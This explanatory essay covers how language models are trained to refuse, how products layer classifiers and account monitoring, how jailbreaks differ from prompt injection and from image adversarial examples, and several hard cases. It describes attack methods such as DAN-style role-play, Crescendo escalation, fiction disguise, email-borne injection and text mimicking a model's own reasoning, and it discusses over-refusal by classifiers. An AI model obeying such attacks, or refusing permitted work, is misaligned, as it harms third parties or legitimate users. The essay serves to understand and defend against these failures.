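# Jailbreaking of Large Language Models and the Ethics of Deploying Them

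## Language models, safety training and refusal

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Such models run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as coding assistants and software agents that act on a user's behalf. The companies that build them write policies on what the models may not produce (the standard example is instructions for a biological weapon) and train them to decline requests for such material. A response that declines a request is called a refusal. A jailbreak is one or more inputs that get a model to produce the forbidden material anyway. Much of the debate about jailbreaks depends on whether a model refuses because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it has learned a habit of declining while still having that knowledge. The way developers train these models strongly suggests that refusal is a learned habit.

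### Predicting the next token

A model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens x₁ to xₙ, it computes P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ), the probability that each token in a fixed vocabulary comes next. The software then picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) describes this loop. The loop has no separate step for deciding whether to answer. A refusal is a string of tokens like any other, and the user gets one when the model assigns a higher probability to "I'm sorry" than to the first words of an answer.

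Those probabilities come first from pretraining. The model processes an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, while an optimization procedure adjusts its parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Each adjustment gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The procedure optimizes only for accurate prediction, so a pretrained model will continue a racist speech as readily as a bread recipe. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the problem as a mismatch of objectives, because predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

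Suppose a developer has forbidden its model to explain how to fold a paper hat, a task that many web pages explain. Suppose also that the purely pretrained model, given the line "How do I fold a paper hat?", writes the folding steps 60 percent of the time. In another 39 percent of cases, it writes something else that might follow the line on a web page, such as more questions from a craft forum. In the last 1 percent, it writes something that amounts to a refusal, since people on the web sometimes decline to help too.

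### Training a model to refuse

Safety training teaches a model to decline forbidden requests and answer the rest. It usually starts with supervised examples. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that Ouyang and colleagues introduced, a team of 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good replies, and the researchers trained the model to predict them, using about 13,000 prompts. This training uses the same mathematics as pretraining, but on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of text. In the paper-hat case, a contractor would write a polite refusal, and training would adjust the model's parameters until refusals became likely after similar requests.

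A demonstration shows one good reply but not how bad the alternatives are. To supply that information, contractors next ranked several of the model's replies to the same prompt. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which reply people would prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model towards replies that the reward model scored highly. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback. Contractors preferred the output of the largest InstructGPT to that of GPT-3, the model it started from, about 85 percent of the time. The gain in harmlessness was more modest. Ouyang and colleagues measured about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked the model to be respectful.

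A later variant, direct preference optimization, does without the reward model, and its formula makes plain what preference training changes. For a forbidden request, as Dashtbani and Dmitrienko explain, the preferred reply is a refusal and the rejected one a harmful answer. Training pushes up the quantity

log [P(refusal) / P₀(refusal)] − log [P(answer) / P₀(answer)]

where P is the probability under the model in training and P₀ the probability under a frozen copy from before. At the start the two copies agree and the quantity is zero. Say that training takes the paper-hat refusal from 1 percent to 97 and the folding steps from 60 percent to 2. Treating each kind of reply as if it were a single string, and using natural logarithms, the quantity rises to about 8. Every term in the expression is the probability of a reply. No term measures whether the model still has the folding steps.

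Human judgement is slow and costly, and a year of contractors' rankings is hard to inspect. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human labels for harmfulness with labels generated by a model. Their method, developed at Anthropic, starts with a model trained only to be helpful. The model answers a harmful request, criticizes its answer using a written principle, and rewrites it. The researchers then fine-tune a model on the rewrites ("fine-tuning" is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data). In a second phase, a model compares pairs of replies using the same principles, of which there were only about ten, and its choices replace the contractors' rankings. The researchers also wanted the assistant, when refusing, to engage with the request and explain its objection. Contractors on an earlier project had rewarded evasive replies, and the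 resulting assistant could remain evasive for the rest of a conversation after an objectionable question.

Whether the preferences come from humans or an AI, the developer's policy shapes the labels, but the model is never given its text and has to infer the rule from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the rule directly to models that write a chain of thought, or working text, before they answer. The developers place the relevant passage of policy before a request and have a model reason about the passage and reply. They then remove the policy from these examples and fine-tune on what remains, so that the model learns to recall the rule without being shown it. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward model that has access to the policy. Asked about paper hats, such a model would first write that the rules forbid the subject, and then decline.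 The chain of thought is itself a string of predicted tokens, and it makes a refusal more likely because the text just before the answer contains a reason for one.

OpenAI has since moved away from treating every request as a choice between full compliance and refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the older model o3 fully answered a technical question about pyrotechnics but refused another that asked for the same facts in more suspicious words. Training on refusals had taught it to react to the question's apparent intent. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 with a reward based on the output, h × s, where h is helpfulness and s is safety, each between 0 and 1. With invented figures, a helpful but clearly dangerous answer might score 1 × 0 = 0, a curt refusal 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and a refusal that points to a safe alternative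 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The trained model can answer directly, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline and redirect. In a controlled comparison on about 9,000 prompts drawn from ChatGPT traffic, this training made answers safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and left safety roughly unchanged on openly malicious ones.

### What training leaves in place

After training, 2 percent of the people who ask about paper hats still get the folding steps. If 100,000 people ask, 2,000 will get them. The 97 percent also applies only to one wording of the request, since a different input gives different probabilities.

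Measured rates also show that refusal is a matter of probability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with the model GPT-5.6 Sol would break the company's harassment policy. OpenAI made the forecast by taking past conversations and regenerating the last reply with the new model, so it describes ordinary use. The rates are far worse under attack. On OpenAI's own set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent of requests and its successor Astra refused 91.5 percent, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

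Several findings suggest that models with low rates of forbidden output have not lost most of the relevant knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback and found that both versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams. The exams covered ordinary academic subjects, so the result shows only that the training preserves general knowledge. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It covers 138 models that researchers had fine-tuned on harmless data. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Harmless data could hardly have taught those models how to do harm. They had lost some of their tendency to refuse, though a simple statistical test on their internal states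 could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

Training a model to reason about policy does not seem to change this picture, at least in small models. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on the safety reasoning of stronger models, then drew eight replies to each harmful request. For a large share of the requests that had produced an unsafe reply on a single try, more than half of the eight replies were safe. The unsafe replies were also closer to the behaviour of the original model, before safety training. When the researchers picked the reply least like the original model from each set, attacks succeeded 28 to 35 percent less often on average across three test sets. The original behaviour had survived the safety training, though these figures should not be assumed to hold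 for the largest commercial systems.

Deleting knowledge is possible, but it takes a different intervention. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents on hazardous biology from the pretraining data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the rest. The filtered models did poorly on questions about the removed subject but as well as unfiltered models on others. They also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, while safeguards added after pretraining typically failed within a few hundred. But they could still use hazardous information when someone supplied it in the prompt. In the paper hat example, this kind of filtering would mean removing every page on hat-folding from the training data, whereas safety training leaves the pages in and makes the model less likely to repeat them.

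### The product around the model

Chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude add other components to the trained model. The first is the system prompt, a text that an application's operator places before the conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* describes the one in the company's own apps, which gives the model current information and encourages certain behaviour. This prompt does not apply to the API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model, and those companies write their own. A system prompt can include safety instructions, and Anthropic found in tests on claude.ai that these improved a recent model's handling of harmful requests. The model receives the system prompt as additional tokens, so the prompt too works by shifting probabilities.

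Classifiers are separate, usually smaller models that check a language model's inputs or outputs and block those they judge forbidden. OpenAI uses two tiers for GPT-5.6. A fast classifier scans every conversation and determines only whether it touches on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model classifies the reply against a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. The two larger models in the family have a further check that reads the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers in its computation, while it generates a reply. If this check flags the reply, the text pauses on the user's screen until another check determines whether the content is harmful. For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers, to make it less likely that both fail on the same input.

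The outermost layer monitors accounts, because a question that looks innocent by itself may be part of a pattern over weeks. Accounts that cross a risk threshold go to automated and sometimes human review, and OpenAI may then restrict, suspend or ban them. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as high-risk, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026).

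Developers can lift some safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic released one 2026 model in two configurations with the same underlying abilities. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted.

### Who can reach the parameters

All of these outer layers depend on the company running the model on its own computers. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Whoever runs a copy chooses the system prompt, can leave out the classifiers, and has no account for the developer to close. Only the safety training is included in the download, and the user can remove it with further training. The developer cannot recall copies once they are released. O'Brien and colleagues call the freedom to modify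 such models the defining challenge of open-weight safety.

Researchers make a related distinction between black-box and white-box attackers. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs, usually text and sometimes token probabilities. A white-box attacker can see the model's parameters and internal states, and so can calculate how a small change to the input would alter the output, or switch off chosen parts of the network. A company's service normally gives outsiders only black-box access, while open weights give everyone white-box access. However, a thief who stole a closed model's parameters would have white-box access, and many people have only black-box access to open-weight models because they use them through someone else's website. Official testers may get something in between. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, what it calls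 grey-box access: the exact wording of the policy, the safety monitor's reasoning, and the classifiers' results in real time.

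## What counts as a jailbreak

People were jailbreaking computers and phones long before there were chatbots. On Unix systems, an administrator can confine a program to one part of the file system so that it cannot access files outside it. The FreeBSD version of Unix calls this confined space a jail, and "jailbreaking" may first have meant using tools to get out of one. The iPhone made the word popular from 2007. Owners altered the phone's software to install programs Apple had not approved, and Apple's updates kept undoing their changes. Owners of game consoles did much the same, and in 2011 Sony sued George Hotz for jailbreaking the PlayStation 3.

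OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and users soon began sharing prompts that got it to break its rules. The best-known prompts asked the model to play a character who had no rules. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, still names two of these characters in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning: DAN ("Do Anything Now") and AIM ("Always Intelligent and Machiavellian"). The new sense of "jailbreaking" caught on quickly. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a March 2023 article about OpenAI's efforts to stop users from tricking ChatGPT into bad behaviour. The article mentions in passing that this trickery was known as jailbreaking.

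The borrowed term "jailbreak" is a slightly awkward fit for language models. Jailbreaking a phone changes its software, and the phone stays unlocked until an update locks it again. A role-play prompt does not change the model, which will refuse as often as before in a new conversation. A program that escapes a Unix jail also gains access to new files, whereas a jailbroken model usually already contained the forbidden information.

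### Four conditions

An input, or a series of inputs, counts as a jailbreak of a language model if four things are true:

- The developer's policy forbids the output.
- A safeguard exists to prevent it.
- The input gets past the safeguard.
- The model's parameters stay the same.

In the paper-hat example, 2 percent of the people who plainly ask for folding steps still receive them after safety training. It would be odd to call those people jailbreakers, since they asked an ordinary question and happened to get an unlikely reply. A sensible test for "gets past" is whether P(forbidden output | input) is well above P(forbidden output | plain request). A role-play version of the question that produces the steps 60 percent of the time easily passes this test.

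A series of plain requests can also count as a jailbreak, even if no single message in it does. If each request has an independent 2 percent chance of success, someone who asks 100 times will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent.

Published definitions differ from these conditions and from one another. NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's main user that is "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". Anthropic's draft framework for rating jailbreaks calls them "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards" and does not mention intent. *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques kept by the US non-profit MITRE, assumes an adversary and also counts changes to the model's weights. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 272 studies, defines a jailbreak prompt as one that "attempts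 to violate" a model's constraints. Read literally, the NIST and *SoK* definitions include failed attempts, while Anthropic's requires success.

### Prompt injection

Willison (2025) argues in *Prompt injection*, a series of posts, that "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" should not be used interchangeably, as they often are. Willison defines a jailbreak as an attack on the safety measures built into a model, and a prompt injection as an attack on an application that uses a model. Prompt injection works because the application combines text its developer trusts with text from elsewhere. Willison, a programmer who popularized the term in 2022, borrowed the name from SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and a poorly written program inserts them into its own command.

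An assistant that reads its owner's email shows the difference. An attacker sends the owner a message telling the assistant to forward confidential sales figures to an outside address, and the assistant does so. No developer's policy forbids forwarding email, which is part of the assistant's job, but the model followed a stranger's instruction as if the owner had given it. The user is the victim here, whereas in a jailbreak the user is getting around the rules. Willison warns that a filter trained on known jailbreaks may let such an email through, because the email does not ask for anything that looks forbidden.

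NIST separates attacks by what the attacker controls. A jailbreak requires only the ability to send queries to the model. Indirect prompt injection requires control of something the application will read, such as a web page or a document, where the attacker can hide instructions. NIST also has a category of direct prompt injection, in which the main user overrides the application operator's instructions. In Willison's example, a user persuades a translation app to talk like a pirate. That is harmless, but many chat products put some of their safety rules in the system prompt, and a user who overrides those rules has carried out both a direct injection and a jailbreak. Willison accepts that there is a lot of overlap. The distinction is clearest when "prompt injection" means only the indirect kind.

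Some experts treat jailbreaking as one type of prompt injection. SC Media attributes this view to OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security. In *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* (2024), the researcher Sander Schulhoff says he held a similar view until a conversation on X changed his mind. Willison complained that an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy misclassified jailbreaking as a subset of direct prompt injection. The 2025 edition instead places both under the broader heading of direct prompting attacks, though its advice on defences still uses "direct prompt injection" loosely for the whole group.

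Grouping them makes technical sense because a model receives instructions and data as one stream of tokens and can confuse who wrote what. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, whose 2026 research Willison summarizes, found that models judge the source of a passage more by its style than by the markers that label it. Text in the style of a model's own reasoning could therefore get the model to comply with a forbidden request. When the researchers reworded such text to sound less like the model, average attack success fell from 61 percent to 10 percent. The same confusion would help an attacker who hides instructions in an email.

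Still, the remedies are different. An operator can limit the damage from a malicious email by keeping private data from the assistant or requiring the owner's approval before it sends anything. Neither step helps against a user who wants instructions for a weapon.

### System prompts, retraining and gaps in the policy

Some users try to get a model to reveal its system prompt. NIST classes this as a breach of privacy, separate from jailbreaking, although many of the same techniques work for both. Anthropic mentions it as a type of "jailbreak", in quotation marks, but does not try to prevent it and publishes Claude's system prompts itself. Getting Claude to reveal them therefore breaks no policy and is not a jailbreak under the four conditions. If another developer forbade its model to disclose the system prompt and trained it not to, extracting the prompt would be a jailbreak.

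Retraining an open-weight model until it stops refusing is harder to classify. NIST gives it a separate entry, "fine-tuning circumvention", while MITRE and Hong and colleagues count it as jailbreaking. The history of the word supports the broader use, because a retrained model is much like an unlocked phone. The change lasts and benefits everyone who uses that copy. According to MITRE, people share such "uncensored" models in public registries.

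Hostile prompts are worth distinguishing from retraining because the two reveal different things. A prompt that works against an unmodified model exposes a weakness in its safeguards, which the developer may be able to repair. Retraining shows only that someone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. A single figure for "jailbreaks" that combined the two would be a poor measure of how well a model withstands hostile prompts.

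A model can also produce something harmful because its developer never thought to forbid it. If the paper-hat policy does not mention helmets, a user who asks for a paper helmet and gets one has not bypassed anything. The developer needs a better policy, because a stronger classifier would still enforce the faulty one.

The opposite problem is probably more common. Anthropic set the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 to block many harmless cybersecurity requests along with the dangerous ones, which it calls a safety margin. If a programmer rewords one of these harmless requests until it goes through, NIST's definition seems to make this a jailbreak, because the programmer deliberately got past a safeguard. Under the four conditions, it is a way around over-refusal, because the policy was not meant to forbid the answer. A similar question arose in June 2026, when US officials treated a report that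 Fable 5 would fix insecure code on request as evidence of a jailbreak.

### Hard cases

Companies hire security testers to break into their own systems, and Anthropic writes that this work differs from the harmful kind in who does it and under what authorization. If two people tell a model, in identical words, that a network's owner has hired them to test it, and one of them is lying, the model receives the same tokens from both and gives both the same help.

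If the policy allows this help only to authorized testers, the liar has jailbroken the model and the honest tester has not. If the policy forbids it to everyone, both have. Anthropic took roughly that position with Fable 5, blocking such work until it could better limit access to people it trusted. If, under the policy, the model should believe plausible claims, arguably neither has, because the model did what its developer wanted given the information it had. NIST's definition covers the liar, who means to get around a restriction, but normally not the honest tester. Under any of these definitions, training the model on more text will not help it tell the two apart, though checking their identities might.

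A similar problem arises when a novelist sincerely asks for a thriller scene in which a chemist explains some work to an assistant, and the model, for realism, includes technical detail that its policy forbids. MITRE lists fiction as a common disguise for forbidden requests, and an attacker could have sent exactly the same prompt. Under the four conditions, the novelist's prompt is a jailbreak if it made the forbidden detail much more likely. It probably also meets Anthropic's definition, though "unusual" leaves room for argument. NIST and MITRE would exclude it, since the novelist is not trying to defeat a safeguard and is hardly an adversary. The prompt reveals the same weakness to the developer whether a novelist or an attacker sent it, but closing the novelist's account would be unfair.

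In other cases, no single message causes the jailbreak. A user asks about the history of newspaper hats, then why printers wore them, then how the brim stayed stiff, and by the tenth question the model has described every fold. NIST and MITRE describe a deliberate version called Crescendo, in which an attacker starts with innocent questions and gradually moves towards the forbidden one. Their definitions do not cover conversations that drift there by accident, but the four conditions do, because they apply to a series of inputs whether or not anyone planned it. A developer that ignores accidental cases loses evidence about whether its safeguards work across a whole conversation or only on individual messages.

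Real conversations can fall between planning and drift. The journalist Ashlee Vance, in a passage that Willison quotes, describes a user, HudZah, who wanted Claude's help to build a nuclear fusor, a small fusion device that hobbyists make. HudZah gave Claude his emails with other hobbyists, parts lists, spreadsheets and sections of books, and asked increasingly specific questions until Claude gave him detailed guidance. Vance writes that HudZah "wore Claude down", but nothing in the passage suggests that he lied. Whether he jailbroke the model depends on Anthropic's policy. If the policy forbade such help to everyone, he did, even though he used largely true statements. If it allowed the help for knowledgeable hobbyists, Claude's earlier reluctance was over-refusal, which the extra information corrected.

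A model with no safety training, classifier or other safeguard cannot be jailbroken, because nothing stops it from answering forbidden questions. Terms of use do not change this, since they restrict the user and not the model. NIST likewise refers to technical restrictions, such as safety training and system prompts. All the definitions above agree on this case, at least in spirit, but it is easy to forget when comparing models. If a model answers every forbidden question when asked plainly, a clever prompt that also gets answers has achieved nothing. Someone who downloads an "uncensored" model and asks it a question is not jailbreaking it either. On MITRE's definition, the person who removed the refusals carried out the jailbreak, and later users are using the result.

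Finally, the model may drop its refusal but get the answer wrong, confidently giving folding steps that produce a paper boat. NIST's definition covers this case because the user intended to get around a restriction, and the quality of the answer is irrelevant. Anthropic's definition covers it too, but its framework rates a jailbreak that gives an attacker no new capability as "Informational", the lowest rating. Under the four conditions, whether this counts as a jailbreak depends on what the policy forbids. The response breaks a policy against attempting such instructions, but may not break one against giving useful help. Policies are often vague on this point, which makes it harder to measure how often jailbreaks succeed.

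### Whether intent belongs in the definition

Several of these cases depend on intent, which can mean wanting to obtain a certain output, to get past a safeguard, or to cause harm. HudZah clearly wanted the output. A tester hired by a developer to attack its model wants to defeat the safeguards but not to hurt anyone. NIST's definition requires only the intention to get around a restriction, so it includes both the hired tester and the criminal. A definition that uses intent to separate good people from bad ones would need a stricter condition.

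The best argument for including intent is that "attack" normally implies an attacker. A definition that ignores intent groups the novelist and the person whose conversation drifted with someone seeking a weapon, so jailbreak figures could make the public seem more malicious than it is. Security teams also need to consider intent when deciding what to do about particular users. NIST suggests that companies might ban people whose intentions appear malicious.

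But a model and its classifiers can infer intent only from text and perhaps an account history. If intent were part of the definition, the same prompt could be a jailbreak when its inventor sent it but not when a curious student pasted it into the same model. Automated attacks complicate this further. NIST describes systems in which one model writes prompts, a second responds and a third evaluates the result, with no person needed to refine the prompts. Whoever started the program presumably intended to find jailbreaks, but may never have read the one that worked.

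Writers on prompt injection have already had to consider accidental cases. Willison describes a developer who built a chatbot that looked up passages in the documentation for Willison's own software. When asked about the meaning of life, the chatbot replied as a witty gerbil, because it had followed an example prompt in the documentation that asked a model to pretend to be one. Although no one had tried to manipulate the chatbot, Willison called this an accidental prompt injection attack.

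It therefore seems better to define a jailbreak by what the input does and to treat the sender's intent as a separate fact. The developer can then fix the weakness that the novelist found without accusing the novelist of anything. The drawback is that a count of jailbreaks no longer measures the number of attackers. Finding out how many people are trying to misuse a model takes other evidence, such as records of what they did with the answers.

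## How jailbreaks differ from earlier adversarial attacks

Years before ChatGPT, researchers deliberately caused machine-learning models to make mistakes. They disguised spam so that a filter would let it through, and altered photographs so that a program would misread them. Inputs altered in this way are usually called adversarial examples. Researchers disagree about whether jailbreaks belong in this category. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) treats them as adversarial examples distinguished by their target, the model's safeguards. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, list the two separately because jailbreaks elicit "unauthorized rather than misleading outputs". The distinction matters to developers because most defences against the older attacks failed. If jailbreaks are the same problem, developers should expect many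 defences against jailbreaks to fail too.

### A small change and a wrong label

An image classifier takes an image x, which is a list of numbers for the brightness of its pixels, and returns a label f(x), such as "cat". Call the correct label c(x). An adversarial example is a new image x + δ, where δ is a list of changes to the numbers, such that

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ c(x).

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is a limit on it. Without the limit, an attacker could replace the cat with a dog, and "dog" would then be the right answer. If ε is small enough, a person still sees a cat, so any other label is a mistake.

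*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes three common ways to measure the size of a change: the number of pixels altered, the straight-line distance between the lists of numbers that represent the original and altered images, and the largest change to any single number. Much of the research uses the last measure and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and aeroplanes. The usual limit on the largest change is 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

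The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label, and found a barely visible one for every image and network they tried. A network called AlexNet labelled every picture in one altered set an ostrich. In another test, a classifier still identified 51 percent of handwritten digits after random noise had made them hardly readable to people, but deliberate changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

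Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation of why small changes to an input can fool a classifier. The simplest classifiers multiply each input number by a weight and add up the results to get a score. If an attacker can change each number by at most ε, the best strategy is to move every number by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The small effects then all push the score the same way, so with n inputs and an average weight size of m, the score shifts by ε × m × n.

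Suppose a picture has 1,000 inputs and the average weight size is 0.1. An attacker who changes each input by 0.01, always in the direction that lowers the score, lowers it by 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1.0. If the classifier labels a picture "cat" whenever the score is above zero, and this picture scored 0.6, the attack brings the score down to −0.4 and the picture loses its label. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by only about 0.03. The attacker's advantage over random changes grows with the number of inputs, and a photograph has many.

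Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they too behave almost linearly, but that part of their explanation has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks were less linear in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. Many tiny changes can provably add up to a large one, but this does not fully explain why deep networks fail.

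### Defences and how they broke

An obvious remedy is to show the model adversarial examples during training, together with their correct labels. This is adversarial training. In one of Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, it reduced a network's error rate on such examples from 89.4 percent to 17.9 percent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the idea as a contest between an attacker and a developer:

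min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the model's parameters, y for the correct label and L for the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is. The attacker picks the permitted change that makes the loss largest, and the developer picks the parameters that make this worst case as mild as possible. If the developer got the worst-case loss close to zero, no permitted change would fool the model on those images. The formula therefore states exactly what success would mean, though only for changes within the limit. In practice, the researchers' best models classified 89 percent of handwritten digits and 46 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under the strongest attacks they tried.

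Many other defences seemed better at first but proved worse. Defensive distillation, for example, trains a second network to imitate the probabilities that a first one assigns to each label. It reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95 percent to 0.5 percent, but Carlini and Wagner then designed new attacks that succeeded against it every time.

Some researchers then tried to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten such methods and defeated all of them. One method gave altered pictures a label of their own, and it caught 98.5 percent of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of the defence. An attacker who knew about it succeeded every time, with changes only about 10 percent larger.

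*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference. Seven of them relied on obscuring the gradient, which an attacker uses to work out how to change each pixel so that the model misclassifies the image. By estimating the gradient another way, the researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was not one of the seven, and it still gave 47 percent accuracy under attack. The paper points out that a defender has to show that no attack works, because an attacker needs only one that does.

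Progress since then has been slow. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists ten defended models whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack ranges from 43 to 71 percent. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) places the best of those ten fifth on a public leaderboard, so better ones exist. In *VanillaBench* (2026), defended models were also between 4.8 and 7.8 percentage points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures than undefended models of the same design. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the image problem largely unsolved after a decade and more than 9,000 papers.

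### One attack for many inputs and many models

Attackers would be a limited threat if they needed full access to the target model and had to calculate a new change for every image. Szegedy and colleagues found early on that attacks can transfer, meaning an input made to fool one model also fools another. They altered images of digits to fool each of six models and tested them on the other five, whose error rates ranged from 2 to 87 percent depending on the pair. Some altered images also fooled networks trained on entirely different images.

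An attack can also be universal. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes a single faint pattern that causes a network to mislabel most photographs it is added to. The same pattern often works on other networks. An attacker could therefore prepare it in advance on a different model and apply it to new photographs.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, did the same for text, looking for short strings of words or characters that would cause a chosen error when added to the front of any passage. Adding three words to the front of positive film reviews reduced a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2 to 29.1 percent. When three other models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, adding a single word made them wrong on more than 99 percent of the pairs where the second sentence did follow. This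 happened partly because some words appeared disproportionately with one answer in the training data, and the models had learned to rely on them.

They also attacked GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. With a meaningless string of six tokens at the start, 63 of 100 outputs contained an explicitly racist statement. The researchers found the string using the smallest version of GPT-2, and it worked almost as often on a larger one.

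This attack closely resembles a jailbreak but doesn't meet the four conditions, because GPT-2 had no safety training and so no safeguard to get past. Wallace and colleagues had nevertheless raised several issues that later came up with jailbreaks. They warned that people with no technical skill could use a trigger once someone published it, and they asked who is responsible when a model produces something vile after an apparently harmless input.

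### The jailbreak problem in the same notation

A jailbreak, as already defined, makes forbidden output much more likely than a plain request does. In symbols, let x be the plain request and U the set of outputs that the policy rules out. A jailbreak is another input x′ such that

P(U | x′) ≫ P(U | x)

where P(U | x) is the probability that the reply to x belongs to U, and ≫ means "is much greater than". Dashtbani and Dmitrienko give a version without probabilities, in which the reply to x lies outside the unsafe set and the reply to x′ lies inside it. Neither version limits the difference between x and x′.

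Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* why limiting how much a jailbreaker can change the input would make little sense. In image attacks, the limit ensures that a picture of a cat still shows a cat after the attacker alters it. A policy against explaining paper hats applies whatever the user writes, so there is nothing for a limit to preserve. The attacker can rewrite the request completely, bury it in a long document or spread it over ten messages.

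Without the limit, a user could paste in the folding steps, ask the model to repeat them, and the formula would count this as a jailbreak. The model would be very likely to produce the forbidden output, even though the user already had the steps. Rando and colleagues use this kind of case to show that nobody has settled which inputs should count as attacks.

Jailbreaks and earlier attacks also differ in what counts as a correct output. A picture of a cat has one correct label, but a model whose policy forbids help with paper hats can acceptably answer a question about them in many ways, including refusing curtly, explaining the policy or offering to help with a paper boat. An unacceptable reply may still be accurate. The same reply could also be a failure under one developer's policy and good service under another's, whereas both developers would agree on the cat's label.

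A classifier chooses from a short list, so a program can check its answer by comparing two labels. A language model's reply of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible forms, and a person or program has to judge what it means. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues used a simple test that searched replies for toxic words in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023). In one reply that the test counted as a success, the model swore at the user, said it was joking and politely offered to help.

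Adversarial inputs are also harder to find in text than in images. An attacker can use the gradient to make tiny adjustments to an image, such as moving a pixel's brightness from 0.50 to 0.51, but no word lies one-hundredth of the way from "hat" to "boat". Wallace and colleagues got around this in 2019 by estimating the effect of swapping whole tokens.

People who attack image models usually try to keep their changes invisible. People who jailbreak a chatbot write the prompt themselves and have nobody to hide it from, except perhaps an automated filter. Some jailbreak prompts contain gibberish, while others use ordinary prose to persuade the model or ask it to play a role. Readable attacks on text are older than jailbreaks. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes triggers that look natural to people and still fool a classifier.

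Jailbreaking a language model takes different skills from attacking an image classifier. Attacks on image classifiers generally require programming and some mathematics, and automated searches find better attacks than people do. With language models, according to Rando and colleagues, human experts still find stronger attacks than automated methods. Many early ChatGPT jailbreaks took only patience and a talent for writing, and thousands of people could copy the results.

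Finally, the two kinds of attack may harm different people. If a car's vision system misreads a road sign, the passengers relying on it are harmed. A successful jailbreak gives its user what they asked for, and any victim may be someone who has never used the model. The contrast is only partial. Carlini and Wagner's 2016 paper also mentions malware altered to evade a detector, which benefits the attacker and harms the owner of the infected computer.

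### The argument that jailbreaks are new

These contrasts support an argument that jailbreaks form a class of their own:

1. An adversarial example is a small change to an input that leaves the correct answer the same.
2. A jailbreak requires no small change and has no single correct answer.
3. Adversarial examples work because a model misperceives its input, whereas jailbreaks work because it understands the request and responds to persuasion.
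4. The methods and guarantees of the older research depend on the limit ε.
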